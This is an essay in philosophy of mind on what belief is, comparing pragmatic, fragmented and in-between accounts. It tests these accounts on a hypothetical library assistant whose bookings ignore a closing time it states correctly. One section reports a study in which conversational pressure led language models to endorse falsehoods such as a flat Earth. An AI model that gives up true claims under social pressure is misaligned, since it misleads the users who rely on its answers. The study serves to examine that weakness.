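*The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2021) distinguishes two accounts of what people believe when their actions and reactions don't match what they say. For example, a mother might sincerely say that her children's happiness matters far more than their grades, while her mood depends on their school reports. On an intellectualist account, she believes what she says, because sincerely endorsing a claim is enough, or nearly enough, for believing it. On a pragmatic account, she doesn't fully believe it unless she also acts and reacts as though it were true.

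In 1979 Saul Kripke stated the intellectualist principle that people believe a sentence if they understand it, think it over and sincerely agree with it. In 1992 L. Jonathan Cohen defined belief as a disposition to feel that something is true when one considers it, whether or not one is willing to act or reason on it. Intellectualists can attribute the mother's conflicting reactions to habit, association or emotion.

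An intellectualist who thinks the library assistant can sincerely judge that the library closes at five has to accept that it believes this, however it makes its bookings. Other intellectualists could doubt that it has the belief, because Cohen's definition requires a feeling, which a system without conscious experience would lack, and Kripke's requires sincerity, which is hard to establish for a model.

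Schwitzgebel defends the pragmatic account as a choice about how to use the word "belief". Ordinary usage allows either answer about the mother, so philosophers can choose the more useful one. "Belief" is one of the most important terms in philosophy, and he argues that it should name the most important thing it plausibly could. In his view, how people act and react in general matters more than what they would say on reflection, which can be called "judgement" instead.

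He gives three more reasons. First, changing one's life is harder than talking, so using "belief" for the whole pattern better reflects what people value. Second, this usage keeps philosophers studying thought and action as a whole, including what people take for granted without saying it. Third, it prevents a kind of self-flattery. If sincere words were enough, the mother could establish that she had an admirable belief by asking herself what she would say, without looking at how she treats her children.

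Schwitzgebel admits that his proposal has a drawback. When people are asked what they believe, they normally say what they would endorse, and on his account many such replies would strictly be reports of judgements rather than beliefs. He also allows that other philosophers may have practical reasons for choosing differently. His argument therefore can't show that an intellectualist has made a factual mistake.

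The main argument applies well to language models, because a user who lets an assistant make her bookings depends on what it does as well as what it says. The point about self-flattery mostly concerns people's consciences, although a developer could take similar false comfort from a model's high score on factual questions.

Most of Schwitzgebel's examples concern values, where vanity or wishful thinking can explain the gap between words and conduct. His mathematical example is closer to the library case. A short line segment contains as many points as the whole of space, in the sense that mathematicians can pair the points off one to one. Someone might accept this whenever she thinks about it, yet regularly draw mathematical inferences that depend on it being false. An intellectualist can say she simply believes it, while Schwitzgebel would say she either doesn't believe it or is somewhere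 between believing it and not believing it.

Aaron Zimmerman's 2018 book *Belief: A Pragmatic Picture* also connects belief with action, but only some kinds of action. Langland-Hassan (2021), in *Review of Aaron Z. Zimmerman's Belief*, quotes his view that you believe "the information poised to guide your controlled and attentive actions". Automatic reactions don't count, so a flinch is no evidence of what someone believes. Despite the book's title, Schwitzgebel groups Zimmerman with the intellectualists for the purposes of his own discussion, because Zimmerman, like them, favours a person's careful judgement over her spontaneous behaviour when the two conflict.

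On Zimmerman's account, the six o'clock booking would count against the belief if the assistant had considered the times carefully before it chose. If it had sent the command without reasoning, the booking might be more like something a person does while distracted. Models may not have anything like attention in this sense, but an observer could at least compare bookings that follow written reasoning with bookings that don't.

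Langland-Hassan objects with the example of a murderer who might pretend for years to be innocent. The pretence guides everything he deliberately does about the crime, and his real belief may show only when he takes a lie-detector test. Since the reactions the test measures are involuntary, Zimmerman would have to say that no belief causes them. Zimmerman could reply that the man still reasons privately from the premise that he has something to hide. Langland-Hassan thinks this reply conflicts with Zimmerman's claim that people have a good deal of control over what they believe, since a murderer with that control could choose to reason from the premise that he is innocent instead.

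### Believers who do not act

The murderer hides his belief by choice, as did the Muscovite who kept quiet about Stalin's purges in 1937. Other believers cannot act at all. A woman who has recently become paralysed may believe that it is raining and not reach for an umbrella. Galen Strawson gave a more extreme example in his 1994 book *Mental Reality*, with creatures called the Weather Watchers. *thought experiments on desire* (2018) describes them as plants that want sunshine and light rain and dislike heavy rain and dark clouds. Strawson argues that they have these desires without any disposition to act. Similarly, a Weather Watcher could see dark clouds and believe that a storm was coming without being disposed to act.

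These cases refute the claim that every believer acts on her beliefs, but the argument from explanation doesn't need that claim. Its second premise is about states that guide neither action nor inference. The paralysed woman may conclude that the washing on the line is getting wet, and the Weather Watcher may expect the storm to bring heavy rain. The Muscovite can use his opinion when deciding whom to trust. Each belief guides an inference or a decision, although an outsider might never see it do so.

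Schwitzgebel would also excuse the paralysed woman, as he excuses the stingy host who keeps quiet about his beer. He contrasts such cases with someone who feels passionately confident of something but, without any excuse, has no inclination to say it or act on it. He expects people's intuitions about whether this person believes it either to break down or to differ.

Excuses can be too easy to make. Milligan makes this point about Strawson's treatment of desire in *Whimsical Desires*. If having a disposition to act means only that someone would bring about what she wants if she were able to and nothing else interfered, then it is trivial that every desire comes with one. Similarly, we could say that the library assistant would have used the closing time if nothing had prevented it, but this supports attributing the belief only if we can identify the obstacle independently of the failure.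 A booking page that offered only evening slots would be such an obstacle. If the page also offered four o'clock, we would need another explanation.

Some beliefs have almost no practical bearing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an American who rarely leaves home and believes that there is at least one church in Nice. She may never act on this belief, but she is ready to use it, for instance if a friend who wants a church wedding asks whether Nice would be suitable. The use criterion requires this readiness, which she can have even if the occasion never arises. Researchers who study a language model can create the occasion by asking it to plan such a wedding.

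A more serious objection is that the criterion would rule out many ordinary beliefs. Langland-Hassan points out that people often fail to act on what they believe because they don't notice that it is relevant. A woman may know that her sister is a vegetarian and still suggest a steakhouse for the family dinner. The objection applies to Zimmerman, who says that a full belief is ready to guide any attentive action to which it might be relevant. By that standard, suggesting the steakhouse even once would count against the woman's fully believing that her sister is a vegetarian.

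Schwitzgebel avoids this result by looking at the overall pattern of a person's dispositions. One of his readers argued that few people can believe in a God who punishes sinners, since so few behave as if they do. He replied that some may believe in a forgiving God. Others may believe in a punishing God but be weak-willed, which shows in guilt, plans to avoid temptation and requests for help from friends. Someone may also have nearly all the dispositions of a believer in church on Sunday and lose them on Monday, in which case whether he believes depends on the period one has in mind.

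Schwitzgebel accepts that some loss remains, and that many people don't fully believe the admirable things they say. But he does not go as far as the Confucian philosopher Wang Yangming, who held in the sixteenth century that a person who claims to know how to treat her parents but neglects them does not really know it. Schwitzgebel would give sincere words perhaps half or a quarter of the credit. He prefers to describe people whose words and actions widely conflict as in between believing and not believing, so even the leading defender of the pragmatic account does not usually deny belief outright.

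### How much use is enough

None of these philosophers says how often a person must use a fact to believe it. Suppose two pupils can both recite that the area of a triangle is half the base times the height. Their teacher asks them for the areas of three triangles, the first with a base of 6 cm and a height of 5 cm. One pupil writes down unrelated numbers each time. The other correctly answers 15 cm² for the first triangle but gets the other two wrong.

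The argument from explanation applies to the first pupil, who seems to do nothing with the formula except recite it, but not to the second. A pupil who had never met the formula would be very unlikely to write 15 by luck, so it probably guided her at least once. It is unclear from her two failures whether she partly believes the formula, or believes it but calculates badly.

A success rate therefore means little until we compare it with the rate expected from someone without the information. Suppose the library assistant can choose among eight hourly slots, from one to eight o'clock. Four of them are before five, so an assistant that chose at random would get a suitable slot half the time. If the library assistant also succeeds half the time, we have no sign that it uses the closing time, even though its success rate is higher than the second pupil's.

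The range of successes matters too. If the second pupil could solve only the triangle in her textbook, she might have memorised "15" along with the formula. The teacher could change the base to 8 cm and see whether her answer changed to 20 cm². Similarly, an assistant that avoided late bookings on Fridays might tend to book afternoons regardless of the closing time, unless its bookings changed when the closing time changed.

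The claim that a model simply lacks a belief is most plausible when the fact makes no difference to what the model does across a varied set of tasks where it should. A hundred bookings made after closing time don't establish that an assistant lacks the belief about when a place closes if it reliably uses the closing time when it drafts a timetable for the user's day.

### Negative verdicts on language models

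Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested whether models hold on to their most basic claims under pressure. Schwitzgebel cites an earlier version, titled *Do LLMs Have Beliefs?*, to qualify his remark that models are very stable about common knowledge.

Sokol and colleagues call a belief "core" if many other beliefs depend on it. Someone who gave up 2 + 2 = 4 would also have to rethink counting and measurement. They expect people to keep such beliefs even when they can't answer the arguments against them. A person who can't refute a philosophical sceptic normally goes on believing that she has hands.

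The researchers presented models with five false statements: that the Earth is flat, that the Moon landing was fake, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, that evolution is false, and that 2 + 2 = 5. The models rejected them at first. The researchers then applied up to twenty kinds of pressure in one conversation. Some appealed to friendship and trust, some argued that a model only repeats its training data and so can't know anything, and others used the model's earlier concessions against it or criticised its style of arguing. None offered evidence about the Earth, Spain or arithmetic. A model "capitulated" if it endorsed the false statement or openly suspended judgement.

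The first round tested eight models available in October 2025, and all of them gave in, typically after three to eight turns. Some of the eight successors tested in February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted the appeals to friendship that had worked before. But the researchers got every model to give in, usually by having it concede a general point about its own lack of knowledge and then applying that point to the particular claim.

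The results count against the stability that Schwitzgebel requires for belief*, but they are weak evidence that models have no beliefs. The researchers ran each conversation five times and counted a capitulation if the model gave way at least once, so they did not measure how often models give way. They also did not test people for comparison. Some prompts told the model to state the false claim plainly and without caveats, and a model might do so only because it was told to. After agreeing that the Earth is flat, GPT-4o described a world in which ships recede without dipping below the horizon. That could be inference from a new belief, but a novelist can also work out the consequences of a premise she knows to be false.

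The experiment also tests only what models say under pressure, not whether they act on it in other tasks. A model that had just accepted 2 + 2 = 5 might still add up a shopping bill correctly. If it did, that would be a reason, on the pragmatic account, to say that it believed 2 + 2 = 4 all along, despite what it said.

The abstract of an earlier version concluded that all current models "fall short of human-level cognition". The later version treats the results only as evidence that these particular claims are not core beliefs under the conditions of the test, and it leaves open whether models have beliefs at all. Developers have since replaced the models tested in both rounds. The improvement between October and February makes it risky to assume that newer models would abandon the claims as easily, but it doesn't show that they would keep them.

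Schwitzgebel's negative verdict on models from early 2025 rests on similar evidence. He observed that they made things up too often, changed their answers, lost track of what they had said and drew inconsistent inferences. Only the inconsistent inferences directly involve failing to use a stated fact.

Goldstein and Levinstein consider another argument for the negative conclusion, one that does not depend on mismatches. It relies on the philosopher Grace Helton's view that a believer must be able to change her beliefs in response to strong evidence against them. A model's weights are fixed, so the information they store may fail this test. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model does update on evidence in its context window. They also suggest that a defender of Helton's view could allow a model to have beliefs that are active during a conversation, but deny that the fixed information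 in its weights is belief. That information could still guide inference and action, so it could meet the use criterion without meeting Helton's.

The argument from explanation also gives a reason to attribute beliefs to a model when doing so helps predict its decisions. Smolin and Wilder predicted the one-off decisions of strong models well, which is strong evidence against denying that such models have any beliefs. Their result is compatible with denying that a model believes a particular fact, because a model could use most of what it says and still give a few answers, such as a library's closing time, that don't affect anything else it does.

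## The view that the belief is held in part

An assistant that often used the library's closing time when making bookings, but also often ignored it, would be hard to classify, like the pupil who got one triangle right and two wrong. Neither denying that it has the belief nor attributing the belief without qualification fits everything it does. People naturally say that such an assistant "partly" or "sort of" believes that the library closes at five. These phrases can mean at least four things, and each leads to different predictions about what the assistant will do.

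### Four meanings of partial belief

The assistant may have a middling credence that the library closes at five on Fridays. Suppose this credence is 0.6, and the remaining 0.4 is on its closing at seven. When asked, the assistant would say "probably five". Let a successful visit at six, after work, be worth 10 to the user, a successful visit at four be worth 8, and a wasted trip be worth nothing. A four o'clock booking is sure to succeed, so it is worth 8. A six o'clock booking succeeds only if the library closes at seven, so its expected value is 0.4 × 10, or 4. The assistant should book six only if its credence in "five" is below 0.2. A middling credence therefore leads to hedged answers and early bookings, but the library assistant gave a plain answer and booked late.

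The assistant may instead have only some of the dispositions that go with the belief. It might say "five" and correct users who say "seven", yet fail to warn someone who plans to arrive at half past five. It need not feel or report any doubt, and its lapses need not follow a simple rule.

A third meaning is that the information is available only for some tasks. The assistant would reliably use the closing time in one kind of task, such as answering questions, but in another it would behave as if it had never read the library's website.

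Finally, the assistant's answer may change from one trial to the next. If a user asked it the same question in twenty fresh copies of the conversation, it might say "five" twelve times and "seven" eight times. This is different from having a credence of 0.6 in "five", because an assistant that had that credence and reported it would say "probably five" all twenty times. The programs that run language models usually pick tokens partly at random, so answers can vary even if the model hasn't changed.

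| Meaning | The same question, twenty times | The same booking, twenty times | Different kinds of booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middling credence | "Probably five" each time | The early slot each time | Early slots, unless a late one is worth the risk |
| In-between pattern | Much the same each time | Much the same each time | Mixed, perhaps with no simple rule |
| Available for some tasks only | "Five" each time | Much the same each time | Right for some kinds and wrong for others |
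| Changes between trials | Sometimes "five", sometimes "seven" | Sometimes early, sometimes late | No kind reliably better than another |

An assistant could fit more than one row. For example, it might be certain of the closing time when it answers questions but only fairly confident when it makes bookings.

### Juliet and in-between belief

Schwitzgebel introduced in-between states of belief in *In Between* (2001). When a person is in such a state, it is not quite accurate to say either that she believes P or that she doesn't. One of his cases is a man who gradually forgets the name of an old friend, Konstantin. At first he can recall it instantly, and at eighty he has no memory of Konstantin at all. In the years between, he remembers the name only sometimes, and it would be odd to pick one moment at which he stopped believing that his friend was called Konstantin.

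Schwitzgebel's best-known case, from the 2010 paper *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, is Juliet, a white American philosophy professor who has studied the research on race and intelligence. She has concluded that all races are equally intelligent, and she argues for this sincerely and well. Yet on the first day of term, the black students never look bright to her. An insightful comment surprises her more when a black student makes it, and her bias affects her grading. When she helps hire an office manager, she needs more evidence to be convinced that a black applicant is intelligent. Juliet may know all this about herself and try to correct it, but she can't be on her guard all the time.

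A simple answer about what Juliet believes is enough for some purposes. Someone who wants to know which side she will take in a debate can say that she believes the races are intellectually equal. A black student who is warning another about Juliet's class can fairly say that Juliet doesn't believe this. Schwitzgebel compares her to a computer that is stable except after it has printed something. He could call it stable when his son wants to play games on a plane, and unstable when a friend wants to print her dissertation. A careful description would say when the computer crashes instead of calling it stable or unstable.

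Schwitzgebel thinks every leading account of belief has to allow for cases like Juliet's. An inner representation can play only some of the roles of a belief, and behaviour can partly fit a pattern that an observer would explain by the belief. People can also fall short of full belief in many ways. Juliet lacks certain spontaneous reactions, while the man in the Konstantin case lacks reliable recall. Schwitzgebel argues that a single number often describes such people poorly because they differ along several dimensions. If Juliet's credence in racial equality were 0.5, for example, she would hesitate in debate, but she does not.

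Other philosophers would give a more definite answer. On Tamar Gendler's view, Juliet believes in equality but also has a racist "alief", Gendler's word for an automatic or habitual response that does not respond to evidence as beliefs do. Schwitzgebel replies that habits do respond to evidence. For example, a driver who starts using a new car park soon walks towards it without thinking. He adds that considered judgements can be stubborn, and suspects that many liberals would be slow to give up their belief in racial equality if good evidence against it appeared. David Hunter's view suggests instead that Juliet holds a racist belief that she repudiates. Schwitzgebel would choose that answer if he had to, but he thinks it leaves out what she would conclude on reflection and defend in an argument.

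Darrell Rowbottom suggests that in some such cases a person's degree of belief changes with the context. Juliet would then believe in equality during a debate and lose confidence in front of a class. Schwitzgebel objects that this leaves open what she believes while she is mowing the lawn and thinking of something else. She could also have both reactions at once, for example if she undervalues a black student's essay while accepting its conclusion that the races are intellectually equal. Similarly, a language model could give the closing time as five and confirm a booking for six in the same message. A change of context between the answer and the booking could not explain that message.

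### Lewis's map of Princeton

David Lewis reported in his 1982 paper *Logic for Equivocators* that he had once held three beliefs that could not all be true. He believed that the railway in Princeton ran roughly north–south, that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, and that the two were roughly parallel.

Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, imagines how someone with these beliefs might behave. If a stranger on Nassau Street asks him which way is north, he points across the street. On the train, he points along the track. To get from one to the other, he sets off at a right angle, as he should if the street and the track are parallel. Each action makes sense given one of his beliefs, but no single consistent map of Princeton would lead him to do all three.

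Egan argues against the assumption that a single body of information guides everything a person does. The usual models represent her beliefs as a single set of possible worlds, or as a single credence for each proposition, and use this to explain all her deliberate behaviour, so her beliefs are "always on". In a fragmented model, a person has several bodies of information and uses different ones on different occasions.

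Beliefs can be fragmented without being inconsistent. Egan describes Lucille, who says "I don't know" when someone asks for the name of the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*. If someone asks whether the name was Gretl, she says "Yes, of course". Both answers depend on the same piece of information. A high credence that the name was Gretl would not explain why she couldn't produce it, a low credence would not explain her "yes", and an intermediate credence would explain neither answer well.

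Another of Egan's cases is closer to the library example. During a thunderstorm, a power cut turns off a friend's television, so the friend goes upstairs to check email and switches on the computer. When nothing happens, the friend slaps their forehead, because they knew perfectly well that computers need electricity and that the power was out. Going upstairs was a deliberate action, which we would normally explain by a belief that the computer would work. Egan says that the friend had the right beliefs about electricity but did not use them in making the decision. Someone who thinks the friend had a complete belief and only failed to retrieve it could accept that description too, so fragmentation is compatible with more than one verdict about belief.

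Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, mention Egan's earlier suggestion that creatures like us may need fragmentation because perception makes us believe things immediately and is sometimes wrong. Keeping a new belief in one fragment would presumably limit the damage if it is false.

### What an agent can use, and for what

Elga and Rayo propose describing a mind by listing what information it can use in which circumstances. They illustrate this with telephone books. In the early 1980s, hackers prized books that listed subscribers by number. An ordinary telephone book contained the same information, but someone who had a number and wanted the name would have had to search hundreds of pages.

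Memory can work like an ordinary telephone book. Elga and Rayo's character Jack has a neighbour called Beatrice Ogden in apartment 23-H. If someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately says that she is the person in 23-H. If someone asks who lives in 23-H, he groans and can't answer. They represent this with an "access table", which pairs each kind of situation with the information available in it. A simplified table for the library assistant might look like this:

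| Situation | Available information about Friday |
|---|---|
| A user asks when the library closes | It closes at five |
| A user asks whether she can return a book at half past five | It closes at five, so she can't |
| The assistant chooses a slot on the booking page | Nothing about the closing time |

They prefer to put credences in the table, so that it can predict choices. Let P_c(w) be the agent's credence, in situation c, that the world is as w describes, and let U(a, w) be the value of action a if the world is that way. The rational action in c is the one that maximizes Σ P_c(w) × U(a, w), summed over all possibilities w. Suppose the assistant's credence that the library closes at five is 0.99 when it answers questions and 0.1 when it fills in the booking page. With the values used earlier, a six o'clock booking is worth 0.01 × 10, or 0.1, by the first credence and 0.9 × 10, or 9,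 by the second. A four o'clock booking is worth 8 either way. The assistant therefore says with confidence that the library closes at five but books six o'clock, and both actions are rational given the information it can use at the time.

The contents of a table can change without the agent learning any new facts about the world. Elga and Rayo ask whether any English word ends in the letters "mt". Most people who solve the puzzle already knew how to spell "dreamt", but could not use that knowledge to answer the question until the word came to mind. In a later paper, *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021), Elga and Rayo develop a decision theory in which successive batches of obvious logical information become available as an agent's attention shifts. That could explain how an assistant might have "closes at five" available while it makes a booking and still not have worked out that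 six is too late.

An access table can also describe someone who is divided but not unsure. Elga and Rayo imagine a witness who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups and confidently helps a police artist draw a fat man without a beard. If she were merely uncertain, she would hesitate at both tasks. It is also too vague to say that she believes both that the culprit had a beard and that he didn't, because this would also describe a witness who drew bearded men and picked out clean-shaven ones.

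Elga and Rayo do not treat every entry in a table as a belief. They reject the rule that someone believes P if she has access to P in at least one situation, although Lewis tentatively accepted a similar rule for knowledge. Under that rule, the library assistant would believe that the library closes at five just because it can answer the question. They prefer to attribute a belief when the table predicts enough of the dispositions people associate with that belief. The table records which tasks the assistant can use the closing time for, but someone still has to decide how many are enough.

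### A profile with numbers

Suppose researchers test a model that has the library's Friday hours in its context window. It correctly answers 20 of 20 direct questions and 17 of 20 questions that take one step of inference, such as whether a user can return a book at half past five. But only 9 of its 20 plans fit the closing time.

These scores need a baseline. Suppose the researchers remove the hours from the context window, and the same model still gets 10 of the 20 inference questions right by guessing, since they are yes-or-no questions, and makes 2 good plans out of 20. Let s be its success rate with the hours and g its success rate without them. If the model always succeeds when it uses the fact and otherwise succeeds at the baseline rate, the estimated share of cases in which it uses the fact is (s − g)/(1 − g). This gives (0.85 − 0.5)/0.5, or 70%, for inferences and (0.45 − 0.1)/0.9,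 or 39%, for plans. If the model had made 9 good plans without the hours, as it did with them, the estimate for plans would be zero.

The samples are small. If direct questions and inferences were equally hard for the model, all three errors in the forty answers would still fall in the same group about 23% of the time, so the difference between 20 and 17 correct answers could easily be due to chance. If plans were as hard as direct questions, the chance of all eleven errors falling in the same group would be about 1 in 7,000, so the model almost certainly does worse at planning.

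A single middling credence does not fit this profile well. It could produce 20 correct answers if the model always gave the likelier closing time, but it should also make the model cautious, and the model made 11 plans that ignored the closing time. The researchers could test this reading by letting the model check the hours without penalty before it plans. A model that was unsure would usually check. They could also increase the penalty for a wasted trip and see whether the late plans disappear.

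The researchers can run each plan 20 times from the same text to find out whether the nine successes were luck. If the model's performance varies randomly between trials, each plan should succeed in about 9 of its 20 runs. If the information is available for only some plans, nine of them should succeed nearly every time and eleven should nearly always fail. The two results would be easy to tell apart, since a plan with a 45% chance of success would fail all 20 runs only about six times in a million.

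If the plans do divide in this way, the researchers would look for what the successful ones have in common. Perhaps the model uses the closing time when it drafts a timetable in prose but not when it fills in a form. The access table would then have separate rows for prose timetables and forms, and on this reading the model can use the fact for questions, most inferences and prose timetables, but not for forms. The researchers could test this further by moving a failed plan from a form into prose, and a successful one from prose into a form, without changing anything else.

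Someone who favours the in-between reading could accept any of these results except one that revealed a good excuse for all the failures, such as a form that offered only evening slots. On this reading, the scores already show that neither "believes" nor "doesn't believe" is quite right. More tests could fill out the description by checking whether the model corrects a user who says "seven", notices when a booking confirmation conflicts with the hours, or revises its plans when the hours change. If it did all of these well, its failures would look like a narrow gap in the pattern for believing, whereas poor results would bring the pattern closer to that of a model that only recites the fact.

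### Whether the table explains anything

An access table can fit any behaviour after the fact. Researchers could put the nine successful plans in a row marked "available" and the eleven failures in a row marked "not available", and the table would match every result. They could do the same for any other set of results.

Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, turns this worry into an argument. People who accept fragmentation need a law connecting belief with behaviour, and he suggests it would be that if you believe P, you are disposed to act as if P is true whenever the fragment containing that belief is active. But Norby can find no account of what makes a fragment active except that its beliefs are guiding what you do. The law then reduces to the claim that when you are disposed to act as if P is true, you are disposed to act as if P is true.

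Elga and Rayo reply that the situations in a good table must be narrow enough to capture most of what the agent is disposed to do, but broad enough to give a reasonably systematic description. A table with one row for each of the twenty plans is not systematic enough. A table that separates prose from forms is, and it also gives a prediction that could be wrong. If the researchers set 20 new plans of each kind, and the model gets 18 right in prose and 3 right in forms, the table has correctly predicted something its makers did not already know. If the model gets about 9 right in each, they should drop the distinction.

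Norby anticipates part of this reply. He accepts that a law would have content if it included the conditions, discovered by experiment, under which people use particular beliefs, but he argues that the fragments would then be redundant, because the conditions would make the predictions possible without them. He also doubts that fragments match any real divisions in memory. Psychologists think that one system stores what people know about animals and another stores what they know about tools, yet a picture of an octopus can remind someone of facts about octopuses but not of facts about spiders. A person can therefore recall one belief without recalling another from the same store, and this is the same kind of separation that Lewis described in his beliefs about Princeton.

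This counts against treating fragments as parts of the mind, and Elga and Rayo do not treat them that way. They use tables to list what information an agent can use, and leave cognitive science to discover the mechanism. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think such a view restates the behaviour without explaining it. They want a fragmented architecture in which people literally store inconsistent beliefs in separate places and retrieve them at different times. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks fragmentation is a promising account of a chess player who overlooks an easy checkmate, since the player has the relevant information but fails to access it. But he calls the division into fragments "a crude simplification".

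Norby's point matters less for someone who relies on the library assistant than it does for a theory of the mind. She needs to know that the assistant ignores closing times when it fills in forms, whether or not anyone calls this fragmentation. To learn why, researchers would have to look at the model's internals, where they might find separate records of the closing time or one record that the model does not access during some tasks.

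Norby also objects to weakening the link between belief and action too far. A fragmentationist who says only that a believer will act as if P is true in some circumstances has described people who don't believe P as well. Suppose you say that the man with the gold tooth stole your hat. A listener who knows the tooth isn't gold may still talk as if it were, to keep the conversation going. Likewise, a model playing a librarian in 1962 will act as if the 1962 opening hours were correct for as long as the scene lasts. The objection means that partial belief needs more than an occasional success. It defeats the rule that access in one situation is enough for belief, but not Elga and Rayo's preferred standard, which requires a sufficient share of the usual dispositions.

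### Whether "in-between" explains anything

Critics similarly complain that the term "in-between belief" labels the puzzle about Juliet without solving it. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue that Schwitzgebel's cases fall into several groups, and that a representationalist would explain each group differently. A forgotten name, for example, has little in common with racial bias except that neither fits the usual pattern of belief.

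Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think the cases seem to lack a clear answer only because Schwitzgebel describes them in too little detail. A representation may be missing, or it may be present but hard to reach. The second condition comes in degrees, because representations differ in how many mental systems can use them, how much effort it takes to retrieve them, and how much they influence behaviour once retrieved. On their view, Juliet has two beliefs in separate stores, an egalitarian one that her planning and speech draw on and a racist one that her less deliberate behaviour draws on.

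Schwitzgebel can accept much of this, because he uses the term "in-between" to refuse a yes-or-no answer, not to explain the behaviour. He thinks a careful speaker should go on to say how the person acts, reasons and reacts. He also doubts that Juliet's behaviour divides as neatly as two stores would suggest. For instance, she reacts to open racism with real shock, a response that is spontaneous yet egalitarian. His forgetful driver, who heads for a bridge he knows is closed, might take the right road if the car in front happened to turn and the wrong one if it didn't.

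A graded description may also be the accurate one. A man who is five foot eleven is neither clearly tall nor clearly short, and once we know his height, there is nothing more to discover about whether he is tall. Schwitzgebel regards belief as "fuzzy" and "continuous" in the same way, so a theory that always gave a definite answer would misdescribe it. An example from Stalnaker, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows how the grading might work. A small child learns to say "Daddy is a doctor" long before she knows what doctors do. At some point she half believes it, because she can rule out some of the ways it could be false but not others. An assistant could be in a similar state if it never made bookings for nine in the evening but still made them for six.

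This defence is stronger for some cases than for others. The child's belief would still be a half-belief if we knew more about her. But if researchers traced all eleven of a model's bad plans to one faulty form, "in-between" would be a less useful description than "uses the closing time except in that form". Even a dispositionalist could prefer the longer description.

### Graded attribution to language models

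Herrmann and Levinstein, and also Schwitzgebel, treat belief in language models as a matter of degree. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, makes this idea central to a view of language models as "minimal cognitive agents". On this view, they may have states like beliefs, desires and intentions, but perhaps few other mental states.

Shevlin distinguishes "deep" mental concepts from "shallow" ones. Nausea is deep, because the word refers partly to bodily processes that a language model lacks. Belief is relatively shallow, because people attribute it mainly on the basis of stable patterns of behaviour. We say that a friend who avoids meat and campaigns against factory farming believes that eating meat is wrong, without knowing anything about her brain. Shevlin accepts that some representationalists require more than behaviour, and that language models would probably not meet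 a definition based on the details of human psychology. But scientists who study vision in all animals use a broader definition than those who study it in vertebrates, and he thinks there may be a similarly broad kind of belief that people and language models share.

Shevlin distinguishes language models from chess computers, which might also seem to meet such a broad definition. A chess computer's "beliefs" concern only chess, while those of a language model cover almost every subject people write about, can combine to produce new conclusions, and guide actions when the model works as an agent. He also points to differences from human beliefs. What a model learns in a conversation often lasts only as long as the context window, and people feel anguish or elation about some of their beliefs. But human beliefs vary too, from a religious conviction that may last a lifetime and shape a person's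 identity to a belief about where they left their glasses, which may be gone within the hour.

He therefore suggests describing beliefs along several continuous dimensions, which might include how well a state responds to evidence, how freely it combines with other states in inference, and how much emotion goes with it. The idea comes from Egan's work on delusions such as Capgras, which Egan places between belief and imagination. A language model's state might score high on inference and low on emotion, while a chess computer's would score low on both.

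Shevlin does not say how to measure the dimensions or weigh them against each other, leaving those details for later work, and he reports no tests of particular models. His dimensions mainly compare kinds of system, so they could show that language models in general have belief-like states without showing whether a particular model believes a particular fact. To apply them to a single fact, researchers would also need to consider how widely the model uses that fact in planning.

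The profile with 20, 17 and 9 correct results shows what such an attribution might look like. Its average is 46 out of 60, or about 77%, the same as for a model that got 77% on every kind of task, but a user would need to treat the two models very differently. She could safely ask the first when the library closes but should check any booking it makes. The second would give her the wrong closing time almost a quarter of the time.

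## The view that the belief is present and something else fails

Alternatively, the library assistant may believe without qualification that the library closes at five, but have made a bad booking for some other reason. People often explain each other's lapses this way.

### Forgetting, habit and alief

Ben, the forgetful driver in Schwitzgebel's example, reads an email about a bridge closure and immediately realises that he will need another route. Out of habit, he still drives to the bridge on the next two days. He also forgets to allow extra time for the journey, and he talks his spouse into collecting the dry cleaning because it doesn't occur to him that his new route goes past the cleaner's.

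Schwitzgebel calls Ben's belief in-between, but Zimmerman thinks that people like Ben simply have the belief. Zimmerman gives the example of a man who absent-mindedly takes his rubbish to where the bin used to be, and says it would be out of place to call him ignorant or to argue with him about where the bin is now. Schwitzgebel mostly agrees, but adds that people could still criticise Ben for stupidly thinking that the bridge was open. Whichever of them is right, Zimmerman's observation suggests testing whether a reminder is enough to correct the person, as it is for Ben, or whether they need evidence, as a driver who has never heard about the closure would.

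Other lapses happen while the person has the belief in mind. Gendler (2007), in *Alief and Belief*, describes visitors to the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass walkway 4,000 feet above the canyon floor. They believe the glass will hold, or they would not step onto it, but some cling to the side and are too afraid to move to the middle. Gendler attributes this to an alief, an automatic response in which the sight of the drop sets off fear and an urge to retreat, whatever the visitor believes about the glass.

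She also describes a lapse of her own. She had left her wallet at home in New Haven, so she borrowed cash from a friend at a meeting in Baltimore. While thanking him and explaining that she didn't have her wallet, she searched her bag for the wallet to put the money in.

Gendler argues that doubt and forgetfulness can't explain such cases, since she was talking about the missing wallet as she reached for it. She also wasn't deceiving herself or anyone else. She attributes the belief because it shows in almost everything else about the person, including what they say, how they would bet, what they infer and most of what they do. The nervous visitor, for example, did walk onto the glass. These cases support the idea that fear or habit can override a belief on a particular occasion, but not that someone can have a belief that never guides anything.

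An alief includes feelings, which a language model may not have. But a habit from training, such as a preference for booking times after work, could override an assistant's belief about the closing time in much the same way.

### Competence, performance and masked dispositions

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished a speaker's competence, her knowledge of her language, from her performance, her use of it. Most English speakers lose track of "The book the student the librarian helped borrowed is overdue", though it follows the same rule as "The book the student borrowed is overdue", which they understand easily. With a pencil and some time, they can work out that the librarian helped the student who borrowed the book. They know the rule, but their limited memory makes it hard to apply.

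A believer can similarly fail to retrieve a belief, combine it with another or apply it. We can call this a competence failure, because the believer has the belief but lacks the skill to use it. The name is a little awkward, since in Chomsky's terms this would be a performance failure.

Philosophers have a related idea about dispositions. In 1992 Mark Johnston discussed a fragile glass packed to protect it from knocks. The packing masks the glass's fragility, which means the glass is still disposed to break but the packing prevents it. A manufacturer could instead toughen a glass with heat, which would remove much of its fragility. The packed glass and the toughened glass might both survive a fall, so an observer would have to unpack the first to tell them apart.

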